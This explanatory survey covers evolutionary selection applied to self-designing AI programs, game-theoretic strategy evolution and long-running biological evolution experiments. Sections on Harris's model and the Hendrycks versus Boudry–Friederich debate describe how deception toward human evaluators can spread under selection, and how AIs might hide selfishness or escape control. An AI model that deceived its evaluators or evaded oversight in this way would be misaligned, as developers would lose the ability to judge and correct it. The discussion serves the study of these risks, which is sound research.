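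Harris assumes that programs keep growing more complex and that design practically never returns to an earlier program, so the tree of programs runs in one direction only. The space of possible programs is large enough for this, since the number of programs that fit into a terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits. Because the population keeps moving to new programs, it can't settle into a fixed mix of variants as it does under random mutation.

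In this model, a program's own fitness matters much less than the fitness of its descendants. Suppose program A has fitness 3 and its descendants all have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and its descendants all have fitness 1.1. If both start with the same share of the computing, A's lineage is three times as large as B's after one generation. B's lineage overtakes it in generation 13 and makes up 97% of the population by generation 50.

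Harris measures this long-run success with the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's lineage grows per generation. The exponent is the geometric mean, across generations, of the ordinary (arithmetic) mean fitness within each generation. A bad generation lowers the geometric mean sharply, and a single generation of zero fitness ends the lineage. A lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 4 and ¼ doesn't grow in the long run, although the ordinary average of the two numbers is above 2.

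A descendant can never have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. When every exponent exists, any branch whose exponent falls below the first program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share, however well it is doing now.

One of Harris's examples shows how much early choices can matter. The first program has fitness 1 and two equally likely successors, with fitness 1.5 and 0.5. In the next generation fitness goes up or down by 0.25, then by 0.125, and so on. A program whose first ancestor took the step down can approach a fitness of 1 but never reach it, even if every later step goes up. Only the branch that goes up every time approaches 2, and the descendants of programs that leave it eventually die out.

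### When a whole generation shares its luck

The geometric mean also appears in work by Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, where it shows that the highest expected score can be a bad strategy for a lineage. In their model, every member of a generation faces the same one of two conditions. Action a works in the first and action b in the second. Members that chose the working action leave m offspring, and the rest leave none. If the first condition occurs with probability p and a fraction f of the lineage chooses a, the average logarithm of the growth factor is

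log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = p. Any other f lowers it by p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Suppose m = 2 and the first condition occurs 75% of the time. A member that always chooses a can expect 1.5 offspring, more than with any other strategy. But if the whole lineage does this, it dies out the first time the second condition occurs. A lineage in which 75% choose a and 25% choose b averages only 1.25 offspring per member, yet in the long run it grows by about 14% per generation.

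The same thing could happen to an evolved AI if developers test every program in a generation on the same few randomly chosen tasks. Programs that specialise in the most common kind of task would have the best expected score but could still be eliminated after one unusual batch of tasks. Testing each program on its own random tasks, or all of them on a large and varied set, would mostly prevent this.

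### Why keeping fitness from falling isn't enough

In Harris's tree, fitness can fall from one generation to the next even with perfect selection. A program exists for only one generation unless it designs a copy of itself, and selection can choose only among the successors that the current generation has designed. If every program designs successors half as fit as itself, the population's fitness falls from 1 to ½ to ¼ and so on towards zero.

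An obvious remedy is to require every program to have at least some fixed probability η of designing a successor no less fit than itself. Harris calls this η-preservation. It ensures that the long-run geometric mean of the population's fitness is at least ηf*, where f* is the highest reachable fitness (or the limit that reachable fitness approaches). This is because, starting from a program of fitness f, the successors that are no less fit than their parents alone multiply by at least ηf in every generation.

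The floor can be well below the maximum. Suppose a program of fitness 1 copies itself half the time and otherwise designs something that doesn't run. Its lineage effectively multiplies by ½ per generation. A rival with fitness 0.6 that always copies itself multiplies by 0.6, so the rival takes over. Both programs satisfy η-preservation with η = ½, yet the population converges on the one with lower fitness.

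Average fitness may never settle. Harris describes a line of programs with fitness 1, each of which passes a fraction η of its offspring to the next program in the line. The rest go into side branches, whose starting fitness alternates between zero and some value below 1. If η and that value are both ½, the population's mean fitness eventually alternates between 0.4 and 0.625 forever. Programs of fitness 1 are present throughout, but never make up more than 37.5% of the population.

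### Locked copies

The condition that does work is η-locking, which requires every program to have at least probability η of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and designs only further copies of itself. If reachable fitness also has an upper limit, mean fitness converges to f*, and almost the whole population ends up within any chosen distance of f*, however small.

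The proof compares the growth rates of two groups. The first contains the locked programs with fitness above a threshold a, which is slightly below f* but above (1 − η)f*. The second contains the rest of the population.

1. Some reachable program has fitness above a. Its locked copies lose nothing to bad designs, so the first group contains a lineage that grows by more than a per generation.
2. In the second group, programs with fitness a or less, locked or not, grow by at most a.
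3. The unlocked programs with fitness above a also belong to the second group, but at least a fraction η of their offspring are locked copies and move to the first. What remains grows by at most (1 − η)f*, which is less than a.
4. No program leaves the first group, because locked programs only copy themselves. The first group therefore outgrows the second and takes over.

This works for every threshold close enough to f*, so fitness concentrates at f*. In the earlier example, locked copies of the program with fitness 1 would multiply by 1 per generation and beat the rival at 0.6.

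Locking is a population's version of elitism, and it has the same limitation. The theorem guarantees convergence only to the maximum *reachable* fitness. If the best possible program scores 100 and no chain of designs from the first program leads to anything above 10, fitness converges to 10. Locked copies don't design anything new, so they can't make a higher fitness reachable.

There may also be no best program to converge on. In another of Harris's examples, successive programs have fitness ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on. Mean fitness converges to 1, although no program ever reaches it. If convergence requires the top-ranked candidate to be a global optimum, this process never converges, even though the shortfall becomes arbitrarily small.

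"Large enough" is also a stricter condition than it might seem. Harris treats the population as infinitely divisible, so a program with any positive probability always gets some share of it, but a real population has a whole number of members and can miss a program altogether. Locking also reduces the number of programs that can design new ones. If η is 10% and no better design appears, the unlocked share shrinks by a tenth per generation, and after 66 generations a population of 1,000 can expect to have less than one unlocked program left. Evolution stops when none remain. Developers could avoid this by storing the locked copies in a separate archive and reserving some computing for programs that still design, much as Rudolph kept the best candidate in a slot that takes no part in breeding.

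If fitness has no upper limit, even locking doesn't guarantee that the population concentrates on fit programs. Harris imagines a line of programs whose fitness rises so fast that the newest always outweighs everything before it. Suppose 10% of each program's offspring are locked copies, 10% are the next program in the line, and 80% are failures. Mean fitness then grows without limit while nearly 80% of the population has zero fitness. It is an open question whether the mean could also keep returning to low levels in such a case.

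### When fitness and usefulness differ

Harris models each program's usefulness to humans as a random quantity whose average depends on the program's fitness. He assumes the population's usefulness is the sum of its programs' usefulness, each weighted by its share of the population.

With η-locking and bounded fitness, the result depends on how bad the worst outcomes can be. If average usefulness is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness, expected usefulness converges to the average usefulness at the highest reachable fitness. This is reassuring only if the fittest programs are useful. If usefulness falls near the top of the fitness range, the theorem guarantees convergence to that lower usefulness.

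If there is no limit to the harm one program can do, expected usefulness may not converge to that value even when fitness does. If one program in a million does a billion units of harm, it outweighs all the others doing one unit of good each. The share of unfit programs shrinks over time, but unlocked programs may keep producing new ones. In Harris's extreme case, a single program of zero fitness causes a catastrophe, and expected usefulness is minus infinity no matter how rare such programs become.

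He also considers evaluators who can be fooled. Each program has a capability part and a deception part, and its fitness is the sum of their contributions. Programs pass on and redesign the two parts independently. With η-locking and bounded fitness, each contribution converges to its own reachable maximum. For example, if capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 4, total fitness can approach 14 only if deception's contribution approaches 4. Evolution does not trade one for the other because, in this model, becoming more deceptive does not reduce a program's capability.

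The argument relies heavily on the assumption that deception and skill at the task are independent. If deception used computing that a program could otherwise spend on its task, the fittest program might deceive a little or a great deal, depending on which use raised its score more. Even without that assumption, a trait that raises the score spreads unless it also lowers the score by more in some other way. Harris suggests automatic scoring on well-defined tasks, which would remove the reward for deceiving human judges, but programs could still exploit loopholes in the scoring.

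Lo and Zhao reach a related result in a different way. They compare lineages that adapt by selection alone, lineages whose members also learn and pass on what they learned, and lineages whose members generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. When learning is effective enough, the last kind adapts fastest, and more variants always speed it up. But if the members judge their variants by a mistaken target, more variants bring them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection in this model acts on real outcomes, so it can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly. Harris's model has no such correction, because selection acts on the score that humans assign.

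Harris lists several things the tree leaves out. Programs in the tree can't communicate, form coalitions, or change how they design successors in response to rivals or human behaviour. They also can't merge code or reuse parts of other programs. Current program-evolution systems do combine ideas from several parents, so the one-way tree describes them only roughly.

### Would selection make self-designing AIs selfish?

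*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection will probably act on AI systems. They meet its requirements because they vary, developers copy features of successful ones, and some spread more than others. Competition between companies and between militaries decides which systems spread. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better. Hendrycks expects this pressure to favour deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. It could act quickly, since millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime.

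Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that this conclusion holds for blind selection, but that selection of AI systems has so far been closer to animal breeding, because humans decide which systems to develop and release. Breeding also meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. Market competition needn't change this, they argue, since airlines compete hard and flying has become much safer. They add that domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe, because an army could breed them to kill.

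They make two replies to the worry that an AI might hide its selfishness from the developers breeding it. The first is that the argument is circular, because an AI would have to be selfish already to have a reason to hide it. The second is that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without prompting the developers to select against it.

Harris's model bears on both replies. Humans assign all the fitness in it, so it is a model of domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense, yet deception still spreads. The programs don't need selfish motives for this to happen; misleading behaviour only has to earn a higher score. The charge of circularity therefore doesn't apply to deception that arises this way. The second reply is harder to dismiss, because Harris keeps the fitness function fixed, while real developers who noticed growing deception could change how they score programs.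 The disagreement then depends on whether developers would notice, which is hardest to count on when selection favours the ability to mislead them.

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that selection would matter much once AI systems design their own successors, since they could plan their evolution instead of leaving it to chance. Planning does change which successors exist, but as long as several lineages compete for limited computing, those that plan in ways that win computing will still outgrow the others. Harris's results about takeover don't require the designs to be unplanned. Boudry and Friederich's argument is stronger if a single system controls all the computing and chooses its own successor.

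Boudry and Friederich accept that selection could make AI systems dangerous in the way Hendrycks describes if the systems escaped human control and copied themselves freely. In the 2026 Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as much as in living things.

Even then, selfishness doesn't win automatically. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) works out when a lineage grows fastest by acting in line with human interests. In the model, some generations are normal and a fraction p of them bring a shock. In each generation all of a lineage's members act alike, so the growth factors multiply over time. Write R for the growth of an aligned lineage divided by that of a self-directed one. The aligned action is best if

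p · log R(shock) + (1 − p) · log R(normal) ≥ 0

Suppose alignment reduces a lineage's growth by 5% in normal generations, and a shock occurs in one generation in ten. The aligned lineage then has to grow at least 59% more than its self-directed rival during each shock to make up for the other nine generations. If shocks occurred in every second generation, an advantage of just over 5% would be enough.

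## What if the best strategy depends on what the others do?

Developers often score evolved AIs by having them compete with each other, for example as game players or as attackers and defenders in computer security. A candidate's score then depends on the opponents in the population, which biologists call frequency-dependent fitness. Whenever selection changes the population, it also changes the fitness landscape, so a candidate at the top may be near the bottom a hundred generations later. The theorems for a fixed measure don't apply, and there may be no global optimum.

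### A stable strategy can score badly

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Suppose a share x of a large population cooperates and members meet at random. The average scores are then:

- cooperators: 3x
- defectors: 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x

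Defectors earn 1 + x more than cooperators at every value of x, so their share grows until almost nobody cooperates. The population's average score falls at every step, from 3 towards 1. Selection could never lower the average with a fixed fitness measure and exact copying.

The population ends up at an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a concept that John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Write π(A, B) for the score of A against B. Strategy A is an ESS if every other strategy B meets one of these conditions:

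- π(A, A) > π(B, A)
- π(A, A) = π(B, A) and π(A, B) > π(B, B)

In both cases, a few B mutants in a population of A earn less than A does. Defection is an ESS because a defector earns 1 against another defector and a cooperator earns 0. The definition compares a strategy only with rare mutants, not with a whole population playing another strategy. A population of defectors is therefore stable with a score of 1, even though a population of cooperators, which is unstable, would score 3.

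### Rock, paper, scissors

Some games have no ESS. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win score 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The replicator equation describes how selection changes the shares of strategies in an infinitely large population without mutation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of strategy i, fᵢ is its average score and f̄ is the population's average score, which is always zero in this game. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so its average score is the share of scissors minus the share of paper.

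Suppose the population starts with 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors. Paper scores 0.4, rock 0 and scissors −0.4, so paper spreads. Once paper is common, scissors spreads, and then rock again. The three scores always add up to zero, so the three growth rates do too, and the product of the three shares never changes. It starts at 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024, but equal shares would give 0.037, so the population can't settle there. The shares cycle forever, each between about 13% and 60%.

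Running more generations only repeats the cycle, and a larger population wouldn't stop it, because the equation already assumes an infinite one. If generations are separate rather than continuous, the swings get wider. The three strategies' growth factors then average one, and unequal growth factors that average one have a product below one, so the product of the strategies' shares shrinks each generation. In a finite population, one strategy eventually dies out by chance and another takes over, until a mutant that beats it restarts the cycle. Elitism doesn't help, because whichever strategy it preserves loses to one of the other two.

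### Indirect invasion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Cooperation has a better chance if the same two players meet repeatedly, because each can respond to what the other did. Suppose that after every round there is a 90% chance of another, so a match lasts ten rounds on average. (If players knew which round was the last, they would defect in it, then also in the round before, and so on back to the start.) Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. The expected scores per match are:

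| | Against tit for tat | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always defect | 14 | 50 | 10 |

A rare defector can't invade a population of tit for tat, because it earns 14 while the others earn 30. But a mutant that always cooperates earns the same 30 as everyone else, so its lineage can grow by chance. If unconditional cooperators reach a share z of the population, a defector earns 14 + 36z. This is more than 30 once z exceeds about 44%, so defectors can then invade.

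García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion. It can also lead from defection to cooperation. Players that defect first and then copy their opponent can enter a population of defectors, since they behave exactly like defectors when they meet one. Once these players are common, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent can get them to cooperate and spread through the population.

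Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy, one that never chooses at random, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated game. García and van Veelen report a broader result from their earlier work. If matches are long enough and the set of strategies is rich enough, then at any equilibrium a neutral mutant, which does as well as the existing strategy, can make it possible for another strategy to invade. This holds however sophisticated the strategies are. In their simulations, populations of 512 and 1,024 both cycled between cooperation and defection, with smoother cycles in the larger population.

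Mutants that always cooperate may even have a slight advantage over tit for tat. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) points out that tit for tat has to keep track of its opponent's moves, which may reduce its payoff, while unconditional cooperators don't have to.

Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, argue that CAPRI, a strategy based on the previous three rounds, is "evolutionarily robust" at any population size, meaning that selection doesn't help any single mutant replace it. A neutral mutant can still spread by luck, so indirect invasion remains possible.

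### Extortion and generosity

William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that a player can fix a linear relationship between its own score and its opponent's, whatever the opponent does. They called some of these strategies extortionate. One example cooperates with a probability that depends on the previous round:

- 80% if both players cooperated
- 10% if only the extortioner cooperated
- 60% if only the opponent cooperated
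- 0% if both defected

In a long match, this extortioner's average score exceeds 1 by twice as much as its opponent's does. If the opponent always defects, both players average 1. If it always cooperates, it averages 2.25 and the extortioner averages 3.5. An opponent trying only to maximize its own score therefore does best by always cooperating.

A generous strategy ties the scores together differently. Suppose it cooperates with probabilities of 100%, 40%, 65% and 10% in the same four situations. Its average score then falls short of 3 by one and a half times as much as its opponent's does, so it never outscores an opponent. The scores per round are:

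| | Against the extortioner | Against the generous strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 2 |
| Generous strategy | 1.5 | 3 |

The extortioner beats the generous player by 2 to 1.5, so it wins in a population of two, where that is the only match. But in any mixed population of more than three, generous players earn more on average, because they do well against each other and extortioners do badly against each other.

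Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, work out when a generous strategy of this kind is robust against every possible mutant, assuming weak selection. In a population of N, the strategy's shortfall must be at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1) times its opponent's. The example above meets this condition if N is at least 5. The limit approaches 2 as N grows, so even in a large population a strategy can be too generous to be robust.

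They also simulated populations that could evolve any strategy with a one-round memory. Except when very small, these populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. So selection favours generosity, but populations still moved between strategies.

Several strategies can lead in turn before a generous one takes over. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) describes an influential experiment with 99 random strategies and a near-copy of tit for tat. At first, the strategy closest to constant defection seemed about to eliminate the rest. Then the near-copy of tit for tat spread, and much later a more forgiving version replaced it.

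Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, find that extortion does particularly well when two separate populations evolve against each other, and that it benefits the population that evolves more slowly. Extortioners' main weakness in a single population was having to play each other, which they never do when there are two. Developers create this setting when they evolve attackers against defenders, or buyers against sellers.

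### A larger population with more mutation

The best evidence that scale helps comes from *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026). Nowak simulated 289 repeated games, including many versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Populations of 100 with rare mutations often got stuck at low scores. When populations had 1,000 members, 1% of whom mutated each generation, and strategies could remember two rounds, average scores reached the maximum in all 289 games, even those in which players do best by taking turns to defect.

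Larger populations did better because they could hold a wider variety of strategies. Cooperation usually collapses after reciprocators drift towards unconditional cooperation, and Nowak finds that variety slows this drift. Up to a certain rate, more mutation therefore prolonged cooperation in large populations, although it shortened cooperation in populations of 100. Above that rate, mutation overwhelmed selection.

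This seems to conflict with the cycles García and van Veelen observed in populations of about the same size, but their mutation rate was only 0.01%. Nowak's populations of 1,000 also spent more time defecting than cooperating at rates below 0.01%, but with strong selection they cooperated nearly all the time at rates between 0.5% and 5%. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (2010), Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami had already found that mutation rate, replacement rate and memory affect whether a population settles on cooperation or defection.

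Nowak's result is encouraging, but it depends on how mutants are generated and how many past rounds strategies can use. Most mutants in his simulations had some probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and few games reached the maximum without this bias. In some games that reward taking turns, populations with a one-round memory settled on a worse strategy that the turn-taking one couldn't invade. They kept turn-taking if they started with it, but didn't evolve it from a random start. The simulations also show that a population can reach the best average score without converging on a single strategy.

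### Evolving against a fixed field

Developers can make the fitness measure fixed again by scoring strategies against a set of opponents that don't evolve. The guarantees for a fixed measure then apply, but only to finding the strategy that does best against those opponents.

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies against more than 170 opponents from the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of strategies for the game. Their evolutionary algorithm used a population of 40 for 500 generations by default. They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the top 11 places, eight of them evolved and three trained with a related method, particle swarm optimisation.

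The leader, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, chooses its move from a table based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves. Its ranking depended on the conditions:

| Tournament | Winner | Rank of EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 176 strategies, no errors | EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 1 |
| The same strategies, 5% of moves flipped | DBS, which a human designed to handle errors | Below 15 |
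| A 2021 tournament | prof352 | 2 |

The last row comes from *Top Score in Axelrod Tournament* (2021), which also gives a long-run ranking with yet another winner, Evolved ANN 5. Harper and colleagues note that they trained most of their strategies on an earlier version of the library, which did not include DBS, and that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents. Even a small error rate can change which strategies do well. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* explains that one mistaken defection can start a round of retaliation between tit-for-tat players.

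The choice of fitness measure matters as much as the opponents. The strategy that always defects won about 162 of its 175 matches, more than almost any other, but wasn't among the top 15 by score. Tit for tat never won a match, because it never defects more often than its opponent. *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wang and Lin, 2017) identifies all the strategies with a one-round memory that never lose a long match. These strategies never cooperate after both players defect, and their chances of cooperating after only they defected and after only their opponent defected add up to at most 100%. Both tit for tat and constant defection qualify, so knowing that a strategy is unbeatable doesn't help much in predicting its score.

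Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, instead trained some strategies to take over a population. Some of these evolved a "handshake", a sequence of opening moves by which copies of the same strategy recognise each other. Strategies with a handshake were the best at resisting invasion. The best invaders were strategies trained for total score.

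Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all settings. Newer candidates include the two-round strategy in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, which is reported to dominate a diverse evolving population, although a simulation can only show dominance over the opponents it includes.

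### When an unexploitable strategy exists

Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are an exception. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any such game with finitely many strategies, each player has a strategy, possibly a random one, that guarantees a certain average score against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability guarantees an average score of zero.

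This lets us define a fixed measure as a strategy's average score against the opponent that is worst for it. Rock scores −1 on this measure and the even mix scores 0, whatever the population contains. But the even mix isn't always the best choice against a particular population. It averages 0 against the population with 60% rock, while paper averages 0.4.

Evolution doesn't select for this worst-case score unless the worst opponents are present, which is why the population circled. Over a full lap of the cycle, though, the shares average one third each. Rock's share ends the lap where it began, so its average score over the lap must be zero, which means paper and scissors were equally common on average. The same reasoning applies to paper and scissors. The population's average over a lap is therefore the best strategy by this measure, even though no single generation matches it.

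### Archives, leagues and equilibrium solvers

AI developers use this history by training new agents against old ones. If each new agent trains only against its predecessor, the sequence is rock, paper, scissors, rock and so on forever. In fictitious self-play, each new agent instead trains against the average of an archive of all past agents. Starting with one rock player, and switching only when another move is strictly better, the archive gains 3 paper players, then 6 scissors, 9 rocks, 12 papers and so on. Each run of identical players is a smaller fraction of the archive than the last, so the archive approaches one third of each move, even though the newest agent keeps changing. Developers should therefore deploy a random choice from the archive, because the latest agent is as easy to beat as the first.

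Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is an algorithm that computes an equilibrium among the agents in an archive, trains a new agent to beat that equilibrium, adds it to the archive and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, if the archive starts with only rock, PSRO adds paper and then scissors. The equilibrium is then an even mix of all three, which nothing beats, so the process stops. In larger games, training the new agent is itself a search that can miss a strong reply, so the final equilibrium is safe only against opponents that the search can find.

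A league adds agents whose job is to find weaknesses. DeepMind used one to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft II system. "Exploiter" agents trained to beat the current main agents, exposing flaws for the main agents to correct. This tends to make the main agents more robust, but it doesn't guarantee that they reach an equilibrium.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, tested an archive with LLM-driven program evolution. The programs compete in Core War, a game in which each program tries to crash the others in shared memory. When the researchers evolved programs against one human-written opponent at a time, the resulting programs together could beat or tie 96% of 294 human-written programs, but a typical one could beat or tie only 28%. They then ran several rounds in which each new program had to defeat earlier winners. Keeping the last ten winners as opponents,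 instead of only the latest, reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%.

Over the rounds, the winners got better against human programs they hadn't trained against. Winners from 96 separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, although their code didn't. This is some evidence of convergence on a general strategy, but Kumar and colleagues describe the effect as weak, and their fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The method also causes part of the slowdown within each run, because each new opponent is a smaller share of a growing archive.

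Language models can also supply the new agents for an equilibrium solver. Kumar and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yoram Bachrach and others, who used language models within PSRO to write programs that play checkers.

These methods work best in two-player zero-sum games, because an equilibrium strategy there guarantees each player a minimum expected score whatever the opponent does. In other games, an equilibrium may be a poor result. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, PSRO that starts with a cooperator adds a defector, computes mutual defection as the only equilibrium, and stops with each player scoring 1 point. The repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, with average scores from 1 to 3, so the outcome can depend on where the search starts. With three or more players, an agent can play its equilibrium strategy and still lose heavily if two of the others change their strategies together.

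## How close have real evolving populations come to the best possible result?

Researchers seldom know the best possible result, so they usually can't measure how far a population is from it. The main exceptions are small fitness landscapes that someone has mapped completely and mathematical problems with a proven limit. In the longest-running evolution experiment, fitness rose for at least 60,000 generations without any sign of a limit.

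### Bacteria that keep improving

In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from two almost identical strains. Nearly every day since then, someone has moved 1% of each population into a flask of fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. The amount of glucose limits how much the bacteria can grow, and conditions are the same every day. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the experiment had passed 82,500 generations by November 2025.

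The researchers freeze samples of the bacteria every 500 generations. The bacteria survive freezing, so the researchers can grow a late population and an early one in the same flask and compare their growth rates. The late population's relative fitness is its growth rate divided by the early population's.

In 2013, Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations, where w is average fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

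- hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007 · t/(t + 4431)
- power law: w = (0.00515 · t + 1)^0.0950

The hyperbola levels off at about 1.70. The power law has no upper limit, but progress keeps slowing, so to gain another 10%, the experiment has to run for about 2.7 times as long in total. The power law fitted the data better. When Wiser and colleagues fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted the later ones accurately, while the hyperbola predicted too little improvement.

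In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then tested both curves, the power law and the hyperbola, with more than 1,100 new competitions. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the average fitness of nine populations rose by 5.1%. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the hyperbola 1.3%. All nine populations improved, so they had still not stopped at a peak after 60,000 generations in a constant environment. When the experiment reached 80,000 generations, the Barrick Lab wrote in *80,000 Generations* that the team was "pretty sure" fitness was at an all-time high.

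These data can't show whether fitness has a limit, because a distant limit and no limit look the same over 60,000 generations. *A Long Way Left Up Darwin's Mountain* (Zimmer, 2013) reports that if the power law held for another million years, or 2.5 billion generations, the time a cell takes to divide would fall from 55 minutes to 23. Some bacteria already grow that fast in ideal conditions.

Rising fitness also doesn't mean that the bacteria do better in every way. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone. Lenski's team calculates fitness per generation, while other laboratories calculate it per growth cycle. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) shows that these two methods can rank the same mutants differently, so the shape of a fitness curve may depend partly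 on the method.

The improvement is probably not an illusion caused by rock-paper-scissors cycles. Lenski and colleagues cite hundreds of competitions among 21 samples from one population, which showed no significant sign of such cycles. But not every population has converged on a single type. Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* (2026) describes two lineages that have coexisted in one flask for tens of thousands of generations.

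The medium also contains citrate, which helps the cells obtain iron but which *E. coli* normally can't eat. According to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025), one population evolved to feed on it after about 31,000 generations. Citrate is far more plentiful in the flasks than glucose, and the population grew so much that its flask became visibly cloudier. Lenski and colleagues wrote in 2015 that none of the other eleven populations could use citrate. Those populations had been improving for 60,000 generations while a large food supply in their flasks went unused, and no one could have discovered this from their fitness curves.

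### A landscape with every peak on the map

Researchers have mapped the peaks for part of one bacterial gene, *folA*, which makes an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) edited nine positions in the gene and measured how well bacteria carrying more than 260,000 of the 4⁹ = 262,144 possible versions grew in the presence of the drug. They found 514 peaks.

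*Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) compares this with a landscape where fitness is completely random. Only 18,019 versions produced a working enzyme. Each of the nine positions can change to three other letters, so every version has 27 neighbours, and for most of the working versions all 27 also worked. In a random landscape, a version is fitter than all 27 neighbours with probability 1/28, which would give about 644 peaks. The real landscape is therefore almost as rugged as a random one.

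Even so, the landscape is easy to climb. The 73 highest peaks are all fitter than the natural gene, and half of them can be reached from at least 69% of genotypes by single mutations that each raise fitness. In simulations, 76.5% of uphill walks from random starting points ended at a high peak, although only about 14% of all peaks are high. Higher peaks tend to be reached from more starting points. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (2023) reports that about three quarters of the strains had a feasible route to antibiotic resistance.

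At that rate, the chance that at least one of five independent walks would reach a high peak is 99.9%. Reaching the single highest peak is much harder, because the same starting point often has uphill paths to many different peaks. Papkou and colleagues conclude that a rugged landscape need not obstruct evolution but can make its outcome less predictable.

This is the best evidence that a rugged landscape can still be easy to climb. Researchers have found other landscapes that are both rugged and easy to climb, including one for how stably an antibody folds. But nine positions are too few to test Kaznatcheev's concern that the number of uphill steps could grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. An evolved program or neural network has far more places to change.

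### Majority classification

A computing task from the 1970s shows that a plateau can be misleading. It uses a cellular automaton, in this case a ring of 149 cells that starts with a random pattern of ones and zeros. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell's next value based on its current value and those of its three nearest neighbours on each side. The goal is for every cell to become one if ones were in the majority at the start, and zero otherwise. This is difficult because each cell's next value depends on only seven of the 149 values.

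A rule specifies an output for each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns of seven cells, so there are 2¹²⁸ rules, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Mark Land and Richard Belew proved in 1995 that no rule can classify every starting pattern correctly for rings of every size, even if each cell can see further. Their proof doesn't establish how often the best rule for a ring of 149 cells would succeed.

Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin designed a good rule by hand in 1978. In the early 1990s, researchers tried to evolve a better one with a genetic algorithm. The first successful rules turned every cell to one, or every cell to zero, which is right half the time. Fitness then jumped when rules appeared that expanded large blocks of ones and otherwise turned every cell to zero. Other runs produced the same strategy with ones and zeros swapped.

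The best fitness stopped rising after some refinement, and running many of the populations for hundreds of extra generations made no significant difference. None of them found a rule as good as the hand-made one. Each population had specialised in expanding either ones or zeros, while the hand-made rule treats the two symmetrically. Evolution would have had to rebalance many of the rule's 128 outputs to reach the symmetric strategy.

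Later searches did much better. David Andre, Forrest Bennett and John Koza evolved a rule in 1996 that slightly outperformed the best human designs. Hugues Juillé and Jordan Pollack evolved the test patterns alongside the rules in 1998, so that the tests became harder as the rules improved. Dietmar Wolz and Pedro de Oliveira found even better rules in 2008.

| Rule | How researchers found it | Random patterns classified correctly |
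|---|---|---|
| Block expansion | Genetic algorithm | about 65% |
| Best early evolved rule | Genetic algorithm | about 77% |
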